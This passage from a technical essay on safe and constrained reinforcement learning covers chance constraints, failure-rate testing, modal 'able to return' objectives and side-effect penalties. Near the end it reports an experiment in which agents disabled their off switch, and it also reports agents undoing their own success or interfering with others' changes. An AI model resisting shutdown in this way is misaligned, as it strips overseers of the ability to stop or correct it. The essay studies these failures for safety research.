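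Discounting can make the expected cost much lower than the probability of failure. If γ is 0.99 and the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters a bad state, a policy that is certain to fail at step 300 has an expected discounted cost of 0.049, so it would pass a limit of 5 per cent. In a run of fixed length, the designer can avoid this by applying the cost at the end of the run, so that every failure has the same weight.

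A limit on the probability of failure may be impossible to meet if the task has no fixed length. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

### A worked case

On each round, a hospital robot delivers to ten wards in turn. On the way to each ward it can take a shortcut that saves one minute but has a 2 per cent chance of blocking an emergency trolley. The hospital allows the robot to block a trolley in at most 10 per cent of rounds.

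A limit on each step would not achieve this. If the hospital allowed a 2 per cent risk on the way to each ward, the robot could take all ten shortcuts, and 18 per cent of rounds would include a blocked trolley. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, call a limit on each step "stage-wise" and a limit on the whole run "mission-wide". They avoid the more common term "joint chance constraint" because papers differ on which of the two it means.

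The union bound is a simple way to limit the risk of the whole round. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With five shortcuts the sum is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so the robot meets the limit. The sum is also the expected number of blocked trolleys, so an ordinary constrained MDP can constrain it without a flag.

With five shortcuts, the true probability of failure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. The bound is 0.4 percentage points higher, and the robot could use that margin to take a sixth shortcut in 22 per cent of rounds.

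Under the exactly optimal policy, the robot takes every remaining shortcut once it has blocked a trolley, because the round already counts as a failure and further blocked trolleys make no difference. It also takes its risks early in the round, because an early failure leaves more shortcuts to take freely.

| Rule | Rounds with a blocked trolley | Minutes saved per round | Trolleys blocked per 1,000 rounds |
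|---|---|---|---|
| Five shortcuts | 9.6% | 5.00 | 100 |
| Five shortcuts, and a sixth in 22% of rounds | 10% | 5.22 | 104 |
| The same, taken first, and every later shortcut after a blocked trolley | 10% | 5.69 | 114 |

Most of the extra time saved by the last rule comes from ignoring trolleys after the first. A hospital that minds every blocked trolley should instead limit the expected number, which is exactly what the union-bound version does. Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under chance constraints can be "controversial" in many applications. When every safe action has a high expected cost, the optimal policy may be to take actions that are likely to violate safety.

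Their method finds the exact optimum as follows.

1. Add a flag to the state that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the agent first enters a bad state.
2. Choose a multiplier λ, pay the agent λ at the end of the run if the flag is still 1, and solve the resulting ordinary MDP backwards from the last step.
3. Raise λ if the policy fails too often and lower it if the policy is safer than necessary, halving the search interval each time.
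4. At the final λ, two deterministic policies may tie, one slightly too risky and one slightly too safe. Draw one of them at the start of each run, with probabilities that meet the limit exactly.

In the hospital, the final λ is 54 minutes, which makes taking the sixth shortcut exactly as good as skipping it. Taking it saves one minute and has a 2 per cent chance of freeing the robot to take the last four shortcuts, for an expected gain of 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.08 minutes. It also has a 2 per cent chance of losing the 54-minute reward, for an expected loss of 0.02 × 54 = 1.08 minutes.

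Wang and Gros had already shown that dynamic programming could solve such problems exactly, but their method adds a function to the state, which makes it hard to compute. For this kind of limit, a single yes-or-no flag can replace that function.

### How much the union bound gives away

Schmid and colleagues describe the union bound as conservative, especially over long runs, while Ono and colleagues find it only slightly conservative in practice. Both can be right, because the amount by which the bound overstates the probability of failure depends on how failures cluster. If the risks at different steps are independent, the overstatement is at most about half the square of the limit, which is 0.5 percentage points for a limit of 10 per cent and 0.005 percentage points for a limit of 1 per cent.

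Suppose instead that a robot takes ten steps to leave a forbidden zone each time it enters. The sum counts each visit ten times, so a limit of 10 per cent lets the robot enter the zone in only 1 per cent of runs. Counting only the first entry removes this problem. If a failure ends the run, it can happen only once, so the sum already gives the exact probability of failure.

Ono and colleagues use the union bound with a Lagrange multiplier. They solve an ordinary MDP for each value of the multiplier and use a root-finding method to adjust the multiplier, usually 10 to 30 times. They tested this on a 100-by-100 grid, where random disturbances push a vehicle off course as it tries to reach a goal within 50 steps without hitting obstacles.

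| Limit | Sum of the step probabilities | Failures in 10,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 805 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 6 |

In the first row, the union bound accounts for only a third of the unused risk. The rest arises because the method returns a single deterministic policy and stops searching once it is within a tolerance.

A simulated Mars landing, planned on real terrain with four million states per step, shows the effect of using one deterministic policy more clearly. With a limit of 1 per cent on the probability of failure, the lander aims for a site from which the rover's expected drive to its scientific targets is 638 metres. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, it aims for a safer site, and the expected drive is 645 metres. The probability of failure is then only 0.016 per cent, because the best choice switches from one site to the other and no value of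 the multiplier gives a risk in between. Randomising between the two could use the rest of the allowed risk, but by the error bound that Ono and colleagues calculate, it would shorten the expected drive by at most 0.67 metres, which hardly justifies it.

### Targets and budgets

A flag is not enough if failure depends on a total. In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor consider an agent that tries to maximize the probability of reaching a target return, like a driver who cares about catching a plane rather than about the average journey time.

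In one example, an agent first wins or loses 1 with equal probability. It can then stop, or take a gamble that wins 1 or loses 2 with equal probability. The target is to finish with at least 0. Always stopping and always gambling each succeed half the time. An agent that stops after a win and gambles after a loss succeeds 75 per cent of the time, but it has to remember the first result.

To maximise the probability that the return reaches a target, we can include the return so far in the state and give the agent a reward of 1 at the end if the return has reached the target and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. If the agent instead maximises its mean return while keeping the probability of success above some level, the problem becomes a constrained MDP, and the best policy may need to be randomised.

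A target does not account for how badly the agent misses it. After a loss, the agent in the example gambles even though it may end at −3. If the agent cannot reach the target, all actions are equally good. A designer who cares about the size of the miss needs a second limit or a different objective.

Budgets can be handled in the same way, by tracking the remaining budget instead of the return so far. If the agent must never exceed the budget, the designer can remove every action that might make overspending unavoidable, which leaves an ordinary MDP. In larger problems, the agent has to learn which actions to avoid. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents the method by Sootla and colleagues mentioned earlier, includes the remaining budget in the agent's state and aims to satisfy the constraint with probability one. Because the starting budget is part of the starting state, a single policy can be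 trained on many budgets and used for all of them.

The paper acknowledges that this requirement can be too strict. For example, if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, there may be no policy that always meets it. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, but training produces a neural network that only approximates it. The method also does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) claims that changing the starting budget during training can reduce them, and proposes two ways to do this automatically.

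Some limits have to hold at every moment. Suppose a robot with a battery of 10 units uses 12 before recharging 5. Its net use at the end is 7, within the budget, but the battery has run out along the way. If the running total of use can never fall, it is highest at the end, so checking it then is enough.

### What can be computed

A flag only doubles the number of states, so it adds little computation. A budget or target multiplies the number of states by the number of possible totals, which can be very large. Xu and Mannor prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, but their algorithm is practical when rewards are small whole numbers.

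Otherwise, the designer can round. Suppose the driver's route has 50 stretches of road and the planner rounds each travel time up to a multiple of six seconds. The total error is at most five minutes, so a driver who follows the resulting plan is at least as likely to catch the plane as a driver with the best plan would be if the plane left five minutes earlier.

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, considers limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, and limits that must hold with certainty. Each limit can apply to the final total or at every moment. In a finite problem, McMahan's algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limits, but may exceed the limits slightly. For a chance constraint with budget B and probability δ, the policy's cost exceeds B + ε with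 probability at most δ + ε. A designer who cannot accept any excess can run the algorithm with B − ε and δ − ε, provided some policy meets those stricter limits.

The method divides the allowance among the possible next states, so the agent chooses an action and a budget for each state it might reach. Rounding the budgets keeps the number of possible values manageable. According to McMahan, this is the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints. It also handles several constraints of different kinds, as long as their number is fixed and the costs are not too large.

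A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Combining McMahan's bounds for a single chance constraint gives a limit on the running time that grows with the 19th power of the length of the run, so doubling the length multiplies this limit by about 500,000. This is a worst case, but the result is still mainly useful for showing that approximation is possible in principle.

McMahan defines the version for every moment as a separate limit on the probability of being over budget at each step, but encodes it as a single limit on the expected number of steps over budget. This is the union bound again, so a run that stays over budget for ten steps counts ten times. If only the first step over budget in each run is counted, the expected count equals the probability of ever exceeding the budget.

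### Checking a failure rate by trial

Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 0.001 per run. If the true rate were exactly 0.001, the probability of n independent runs without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. A designer who observes 2,995 runs without a failure can therefore claim a rate below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence.

The number of runs needed is close to 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 10 per cent takes 29 runs, 1 per cent takes 299 and 0.01 per cent takes 29,956.

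A 95 per cent confidence level means that a policy that fails at a rate of 0.001 or more passes the test at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that a policy that has passed is safe also depends on how many of the policies tested are unsafe, so it need not be 95 per cent. If a team tests twenty policies that each fail at a rate of 0.001, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

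Good policies often fail this test too. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed rate, has at least one failure in 26 per cent of such tests. To allow for one failure, the designer needs about 4,740 runs and has to choose this number before starting, because adding runs only after seeing a failure makes unsafe policies more likely to pass.

In the grid experiment by Ono and colleagues, the strictest limit on the probability of failure was 0.1 per cent. Under that limit, the policy failed six times in 10,000 simulated runs. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.12 per cent, so even 10,000 simulated runs don't establish that the policy meets the limit. The union bound does establish it, but only if the model is correct.

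### When deployment differs from testing

The calculation assumes that test runs are independent and come from the same conditions as real use. If 1 per cent of real runs take place in fog, which the tests never included, and the policy fails in 10 per cent of those, fog alone brings the failure probability to the limit of 0.001. If the 2,995 runs used only 30 floor plans and failures depend mostly on the floor plan, the test is closer to 30 independent runs than to 2,995. The length of a run also matters, since a failure rate of 0.001 per hour becomes about 0.8 per cent over an eight-hour shift. The result applies only to the policy tested, so an agent that keeps learning afterwards needs a new test.

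More runs in the same simulator don't correct errors in its probabilities. Suppose the hospital's simulator puts the chance of blocking a trolley at 2 per cent per shortcut and the true chance is 3 per cent. With five shortcuts per round, 14.1 per cent of rounds include a blocked trolley, instead of the predicted 9.6 per cent. To keep that share within 10 per cent for any true chance up to 3 per cent, a robot that takes the same number of shortcuts in every round can take at most three.

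Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, add this kind of caution to the constrained problem. Their agent maximises its worst-case reward over all transition functions within a set distance of the simulator's, and it must meet a limit on an expected total under every one of them.

They show that the agent may then need to include its remaining budget in the state even when the limit is on an expected value, which an ordinary constrained MDP never requires. In their example, the agent first receives either one unit of reward or one unit of safety at random, each with probability 1/2 in the simulator. It then chooses one more unit of either kind, and its expected total safety must be at least one unit. An agent that remembers the first step can always choose the other kind, so it gets one unit of each whatever the true probabilities are.

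An agent without memory has to guard against unfavourable probabilities in both directions. If the true probabilities can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, it has to choose the safe option 60 per cent of the time, and its worst-case expected reward is only 0.8.

Meeting the limit under every model in a set protects the agent only against the differences from the simulator that the designer includes. Ganguly and Ghosh measure distance in three ways, and two of them, the chi-squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exclude any transition that has probability zero in the simulator. With either measure, a policy can meet its limit under every model and still have no protection against a kind of failure that is impossible in the simulator.

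## Specifying what an agent must remain able to do

A limit on the failure rate depends only on which trajectories occur and how often. Some instructions also concern trajectories that never occur. The main example in Skalse and Abate is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its start state. An agent can follow this instruction without ever going back, and two agents that behave identically can differ in whether they follow it.

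Skalse and Abate take the distinction between what happens and what can happen from philosophy. For example, the claim that nothing *can* travel faster than light is modal, and it is stronger than the claim that nothing does. In an MDP, the transition function determines what can happen, so an agent can reach a state if some policy gets there with positive probability.

They argue that modal instructions can make an agent more robust to errors in its simulator. Suppose a simulated robot never slips. An agent told only to avoid falling off a ledge may walk along the edge, because it never falls in the simulator. An agent told to avoid places from which it *could* quickly fall stays away from the edge, since one deliberate step would take it over. If the real floor is slippery, only the second agent is safe. Like the worst-case limits in the previous section, though, modal instructions don't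 protect against accidents that are impossible in the simulator.

### Modal rewards and Theorem 3

A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) assigns each step a number that depends on the state, the action and the whole transition function τ. For example, the agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it cannot return to the start.

A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward gives the same ordering of policies as the modal reward under every transition function τ. A vacuous reward can still vary with τ. For example, it might be twice as large in one environment as in another, which doesn't change the ordering of policies in either.

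Theorem 3 shows that, for any modal reward and any single transition function, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent, meaning that it is correct in that environment. But unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent, meaning correct in every environment.

1. Fix τ. The modal reward is now just a number for each state and action, so let R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ). Every policy earns the same under both, and the two orders match.
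2. Suppose some ordinary reward matches the modal reward's policy order under every τ. Then the modal reward is vacuous by definition. So a modal reward that isn't vacuous has no such match.

The second part only restates the definition of "vacuous", so the theorem does not show that any particular task is out of reach. Showing that requires finding environments in which the task gives different rankings.

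### Two rooms and a door

An agent at the start can stay there and earn no reward, go to room A for a reward of 0.5 per step, or go to room B for a reward of 1 per step. In either room, it can stay or try to leave. Room A's door always works. Room B's door works in one of two environments and is stuck in the other, where an agent that tries to leave stays in B. The designer imposes a penalty of 2 for each step the agent spends in a place from which it can't return to the start.

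With a discount factor of 1/2, the steps after the first have a total weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, so the returns are easy to calculate.

| Policy | B's door works | B's door is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to B and stay | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The task ranks B first if the door works and A first if it doesn't. But neither policy tries B's door, so each produces the same trajectory in both environments. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same return in both environments, and so ranks the two policies the same way in both. The task is not vacuous, and by Theorem 3 no ordinary reward expresses it in both environments.

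This problem is harder than those in the earlier sections. Adding the return so far to the state makes a risk-averse utility or a limit on the probability of failure manageable. Here the complete histories are identical, so adding them to the state doesn't help. CVaR, a chance constraint or any other function of the distribution of trajectories fails for the same reason, unless its definition also refers to the transition function.

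In either environment alone, the designer can write the reward directly, with each step in B earning 1 if the door works and −1 if it is stuck. But with a penalty of less than 0.5 a step, the agent would go to B even if the door were stuck. A designer who wants an absolute rule can instead forbid every state with no way back.

### Finding the states with a way back

If the transition function is known, a computer can find every state from which the agent can return.

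1. Start with a set that contains only the start state.
2. Add every state in which some action has a positive chance of leading into the set.
3. Repeat until the set stops growing. States outside it have no way back.
4. Apply the penalty in those states and solve the resulting ordinary MDP.

This search counts a one-in-a-million chance of returning as a way back. A designer who wants a reliable way back needs a number instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as the highest value that any policy can give to the expectation of γᵣ^N, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if x and y are the same state, and otherwise

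reachability of y from x = γᵣ × the maximum over actions of the expected reachability of y from the next state.

If γᵣ is 1, the reachability of y is the highest possible probability of ever reaching it. The equation then has more than one solution, because for a stuck room B it reduces to B's reachability equals itself, which is true of any number. Repeated updates give the right answer if they start from 0, but if they start from 1, the stuck room's value stays at 1, as if there were a way out.

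A discount below 1 removes this ambiguity but makes reachability depend on distance as well as risk. With γᵣ = 0.99, a certain return that takes 100 steps has a reachability of 0.37, the same as a 37 per cent chance of returning almost at once. A designer who cares only about risk should use γᵣ = 1 and start from 0.

An agent can also learn reachability from experience. The agents in the 2018 experiments began by treating every state as unreachable from every other. Whenever an agent moved from s to s′, it recorded that every state known to reach s could also reach every state known to be reachable from s′. This rule assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. It also means that the agent treats every unfamiliar room as one it can't leave until it has found a way out, and that it has to enter B to discover that its door is stuck. In a simulator the designer can then reset the run, but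 a real robot would need other evidence, such as a floor plan.

More recent methods learn related values with neural networks, but these values often measure what an agent will do under its own policy rather than what it could do. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an update rule for certifying that an agent is likely enough to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. Repeated updates converge to a unique solution, but the rule averages over the actions of the agent's own policy. To measure what the agent could do, the update has to use the best available action instead.

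### Learning other abilities

In an appendix, Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for a wide class of modal tasks. They define an affordance as another task the agent could carry out, with its own reward and discount factor. The main reward can depend on the best value the agent could get on each affordance from the current state and from the next one.

To keep the agent able to return to its start state, one affordance defines a reward of 1 for entering that state, with a discount factor very close to 1. The agent receives r × tanh(V), where r is the ordinary task reward and V is the best value of this affordance from the next state. tanh(V) rises from 0 towards 1 as V grows. If the next state has no way back, V = 0 and the agent receives a reward of 0.

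To keep the agent away from places where it could quickly get into danger, the affordance gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the agent receives its task reward r minus the affordance's value V. If entering an unsafe state ends the run, the penalty is 1 when the agent is one step away, 0.24 at five steps and 0.04 at ten.

The learning procedure goes as follows.

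1. Keep one table of action values for the main task and one for each affordance.
2. After each step, update every affordance's table with a rule such as Q-learning, which can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another.
3. Estimate the main reward from the current affordance values, and use it to update the main table.
4. Mostly choose actions that look best for the main task, but never stop exploring.

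The affordance values converge if the agent keeps trying every action. The main reward is a continuous function of these values, so it converges too. Skalse and Abate expect that one can also prove that the policy converges, but they did not implement the method. They worry that an agent that explores mainly where the main reward is high will learn little about what it could do elsewhere.

The formula for returning to the start has two problems of its own. First, if the task reward is negative, such as −1 per step, multiplying it by 0 makes a state with no way back better than any other, so the agent will try to trap itself. Subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying avoids this. Second, the affordance gives its reward again each time the agent re-enters the start. Suppose the agent has a single 1 per cent chance of getting back, after which it could leave and return every two steps. With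 a discount factor of 0.99, V is about 0.5, and the agent keeps 46 per cent of its task reward even though it will almost certainly never return. Ending the affordance task at the first return fixes this.

### Why the logic has to branch

Linear temporal logic can express that the agent eventually returns to the start, but not that it always remains able to return. A formula in this logic describes a single path, and it holds in an environment if it is true of every possible path. Every sequence of rooms that is possible when B's door is stuck is also possible when the door works, because the agent can choose to stay in B. So any linear formula about the agent's location that holds when the door works also holds when it is stuck. But the agent always remains able to return only when the door works, so no such formula can express this property.

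Computation tree logic (CTL) describes a tree of possible futures instead of a single path. It can express the requirement that from every point on every path, there exists a path back to the start. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "there exists" with a probability, as in "the agent reaches the start with probability at least 0.9".

A PCTL formula does not necessarily express what an agent is able to do. One normally evaluates it on a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it, and an MDP becomes a Markov chain once the policy is fixed. Under the policy "go to B and stay", the probability of getting back from B is 0 even if the door works. To express the ability to return, the designer must require that at every state the agent visits under its own policy, the *highest* probability of return over all policies is at least 0.9.

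Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use PCTL to express norms, meaning obligations and prohibitions that restrict how an agent pursues its reward. For example, a home care robot should do its tasks quickly but respect private spaces and ideas of decency. The agent maximises its reward among policies whose Markov chain satisfies the PCTL formula, so these norms concern what the agent will do. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. In each state, it keeps only the actions that leave the probability of satisfying the norm high enough, and switches to the one with the highest value if this is an improvement.

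In tests on two small environments, the algorithm found the best policy in the one with four states. In the one with six states, it stopped at policies that no single change could improve, although better ones existed. Occasional random choices helped, but at most 42 of 100 runs reached the best policy for the harder of the two norms tested there.

Makarova and Abbas claim that every update keeps the norm satisfied, but the algorithm as printed does not ensure this. It checks each action on the assumption that the agent will follow the *old* policy afterwards. Suppose a run begins in room A, the norm requires the agent to reach the start with probability at least 0.9, and the current policy leaves A at once. Staying in A for one step passes the check, because the old policy would leave on the next step. If staying earns more, the update makes the agent stay in A forever, which breaks the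 norm. Rechecking the whole formula before accepting a change would prevent this.

They also suspect that Markov rewards cannot capture PCTL norms in general, though researchers have proved this only for linear temporal logic. A simple example confirms it if policies may randomise. An agent chooses once between a goal and a dead end, and must reach the goal with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Every Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy, which reaches the goal with probability 0 or 1.

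### Penalties for side effects

Researchers had been optimising modal objectives for years before Skalse and Abate named them, mostly to stop agents from causing needless damage. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase, but few designers would think to list every object it must leave alone. They can instead penalise the robot for losing the ability to do later tasks, since breaking the vase rules out any task that needs the vase.

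The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues discusses an older approach, which requires the agent to keep its starting state reachable. This is too strict as a rule, because an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. If the agent is instead penalized for making the starting state unreachable, the penalty is the same however much damage it does. Once it has broken one egg, it can set the kitchen on fire without increasing its penalty.

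Relative reachability fixes this by comparing the current state with a baseline state. For every state in the environment, it measures how much harder that state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, counts any improvement as 0, and averages the results. The average is higher for a burnt kitchen than for a broken egg because a burnt kitchen rules out many more states.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure.

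| Baseline | Compare with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing all along | The agent undoes its own success |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing on the last step | The agent ignores harm that it has already set in motion |

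The 2018 experiments used small grid worlds to test for such behaviour. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty made the agent collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided both behaviours.

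The researchers chose each penalty's weight by how well the agent did on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. The results therefore show that some penalties have a good weight, but not that a designer would find it without such a measure.

#### Attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalty as

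Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a default action such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking the given action. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty, usually after dividing the penalty by a scale factor.

In the two-room example, the agent's choice depends heavily on the settings. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step at the start, staying put is the default action, and the scale factor is 1. With an auxiliary discount factor of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5λ for entering a room with a working door and λ for entering room B when its door is stuck. In the stuck-door case, the agent's score is 1 − λ for B, half of that for A and 0 for staying at the start. It goes to B if λ is below 1 and stays at the start if λ is above 1, so no value of λ reliably sends it to A. With an auxiliary discount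 factor of 0.9, the penalties are 0.9λ and 9λ, and any λ from about 0.07 to 0.55 sends the agent to A when B's door is stuck and to B when it works.

Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method. The method requires the best return under every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent does something undesirable. Their method replaces the auxiliary returns with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts λ during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a target.

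#### Future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else later. The agent receives an extra reward for how well it could carry out a random future task from its current state. In the paper's version, each future task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely. If the only future task is to reach the starting state, the extra reward becomes the older reward for reversibility.

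This extra reward also encourages interference, which the paper defines as departing from a default policy for any purpose other than the current task. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent stops it. Stopping the change keeps both states within reach. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping it earns more of the extra reward unless a future task in state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as one in state 0.

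The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the default policy from the start. The real agent receives the reward for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If the environment is deterministic, the reward for each task is the lower of the two agents' values. No policy can therefore earn more than the default policy, which matches the second agent exactly, so the real agent has no incentive to interfere.

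The proof does not cover random environments, and a small example shows why. Suppose a cat knocks over a vase with probability 1/2 unless the agent guards it, and the second agent's world has independent random events. Both vases survive with probability 1/4 if the real agent does nothing and 1/2 if it guards its vase, so the agent earns more by interfering with the cat.

The paper compares the methods on several grid worlds. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run, where lower is better. "Learned" means a neural network estimated the future-task values.

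| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with default policy, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with default policy, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

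The researchers used the largest weight on future tasks that still let the agent do its current task. Choosing the weight this way doesn't require a hidden measure. Exact values worked well but didn't scale even to three boxes, where learned values removed only about two thirds of the side effects.

The two papers disagree about baselines. The 2018 paper recommends the stepwise baseline because it stops agents from undoing their own success. The 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start. In its example, an agent opens a door to go to a shop, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the broken vase becomes the default outcome as soon as the door is open, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both cancel an earlier effect, and a baseline alone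 doesn't distinguish the effects the designer wanted from those the designer didn't. The 2020 experiments also leave out the rescued-vase test, which the inaction baseline had failed.

These experiments are still a long way from current AI agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for unwanted side effects of language-model agents during evaluation, for example by replacing the agent's real tools with a model that imitates them. Such tests can show that an agent deletes files it should have kept, but they don't give the agent an objective that discourages this.

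### Is a reward that needs a model still reinforcement learning?

By Theorem 3, every modal task can be expressed as an ordinary reward in each known environment. But Skalse and Abate argue that finding this reward can require listing by hand every state from which the agent can return, and that a method that needs a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning.

That claim is too strong, because model-based reinforcement learning, a large part of the field, has agents learn a model from experience, and the method Skalse and Abate sketch learns the values of affordances without a model. The designer writes a single rule, such as "subtract 2 wherever there is no way back", and the agent learns where it applies. A defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly say that the agent still maximises an expected sum of numbers, but the designer could not have written down those numbers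 for each state and action before knowing the environment.

Adding the environment to the state seems to avoid this problem. If the state records whether B's door works, an ordinary reward can be 1 in B when the door works and −1 when it is stuck. If the agent cannot observe the door, the state can instead include the probability b that the agent assigns to the door working. A step in B then has an expected reward of 2b − 1, which is more than A's 0.5 when b is above 0.75.

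This restores an ordinary reward but changes the task. The original objective ranks policies separately in each environment, while the new one averages over environments. At b = 0.8 the agent goes to B, and one time in five it can never return. The designer also has to list the possible environments in advance, assign them probabilities and work out which states have a way back in each. The reward offers no protection in an environment missing from the list. In effect, the designer has combined all the listed environments into one large known environment, where the first part of Theorem 3 applies.

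### Able to return, but never willing

An agent can satisfy a modal objective by keeping a way back that it will never use. This suits the desert driver, who keeps enough fuel to get back to the last petrol station as a reserve. But a warehouse owner who wants robots to come back when called needs them to actually return. The owner should add the call to the state and reward the robots for returning after it, which is an ordinary objective about what happens.

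The reverse also occurs. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* limits expected future cost after every history the agent can reach, so a robot that enters a narrow passage near people must keep its later risk of collision low. That risk depends on the policy the robot will follow, so the limit lets the robot enter even if it could easily hit someone, as long as its policy never does so. A modal limit that forbids being *able* to hit someone would keep the robot out of the passage. The modal limit is safer if the designer doubts that the robot will follow its policy, but needlessly strict otherwise.

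Reachability can also overstate what an agent is able to do, because it assumes the best possible policy, even if the agent has never learned it. The exit of a maze may be reachable for a robot that still wanders until its battery runs out. If the agent has to use an ability at short notice, the designer should count only policies that the agent has learned and tested.

Finally, the designer must decide whose options to protect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future-task and attainable-utility methods protect the agent's own options. For example, a robot parked in a doorway can still go anywhere, even though it blocks everyone else. The paper instead first limits harm to others, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit.

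An agent that protects its own options may resist being switched off. In one of the 2018 experiments, agents using the inaction baseline disabled their off switch when relative reachability or attainable utility penalised only lost options. An agent that does nothing gets switched off and has few options left, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, which these penalties ignore. Agents left the switch alone when the penalty also covered gains, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

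## Choosing between a larger state, a richer objective and an approximate reward

The impossibility results in the earlier sections assume a fixed set of states. Skalse and Abate count a reward as equivalent to a multi-objective task only if both problems have the same states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor. Szepesvári claims only that constrained MDPs can't be turned into ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. But the designer chooses what the state records, so a defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the chosen state was too small, and that a single reward is always sufficient if the state is large enough.

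### What a larger state can do

If the state is the whole history, a reward can express any preferences that satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because the reward for each step can be the utility that step adds. But the history can take too much memory, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are up to about 10¹⁹ possible histories of ten steps.

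Usually the designer needs far less than the whole history. For the task of taking exactly one of two payments, a single flag recording whether the agent took the first payment is enough. Taking the first payment earns a reward of 1. Taking the second earns 1 if the agent left the first and −1 otherwise. Taking exactly one payment then scores 1, and taking both or neither scores 0. No Markov reward on the original states can produce these scores.

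The designer can also keep the record and send the agent only the resulting reward. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer observe more than the agent does. This is enough to define the objective, but the agent may not be able to achieve it. In the coin problem with a variance penalty, an agent that can't see or remember the coin's result can't choose the opposite, whatever reward the designer sends.

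| Objective | Missing from the state | What to add | What stays outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two payments | Whether the agent took the first | A flag | Nothing |
| Sum of rewards with different discount factors | How long the run has lasted | The time | Nothing |
| Expected utility of the return | Earlier rewards | The return so far | Nothing |
| Probability of reaching a target return | Earlier rewards | The return so far | Nothing |
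| Mean minus a variance penalty | Earlier rewards | The return so far | A search over a number, m |
| CVaR of the return | Earlier rewards | The remaining threshold | A search over a number, b |
| Limit on an expected cost | Nothing | Nothing | A multiplier and, often, randomisation |
| Limit on a probability | Whether the event has happened | A flag or a running total | A multiplier and, often, randomisation |
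| Staying able to do something | What the agent could reach | The transition function, or a belief about it | Working out what is reachable |

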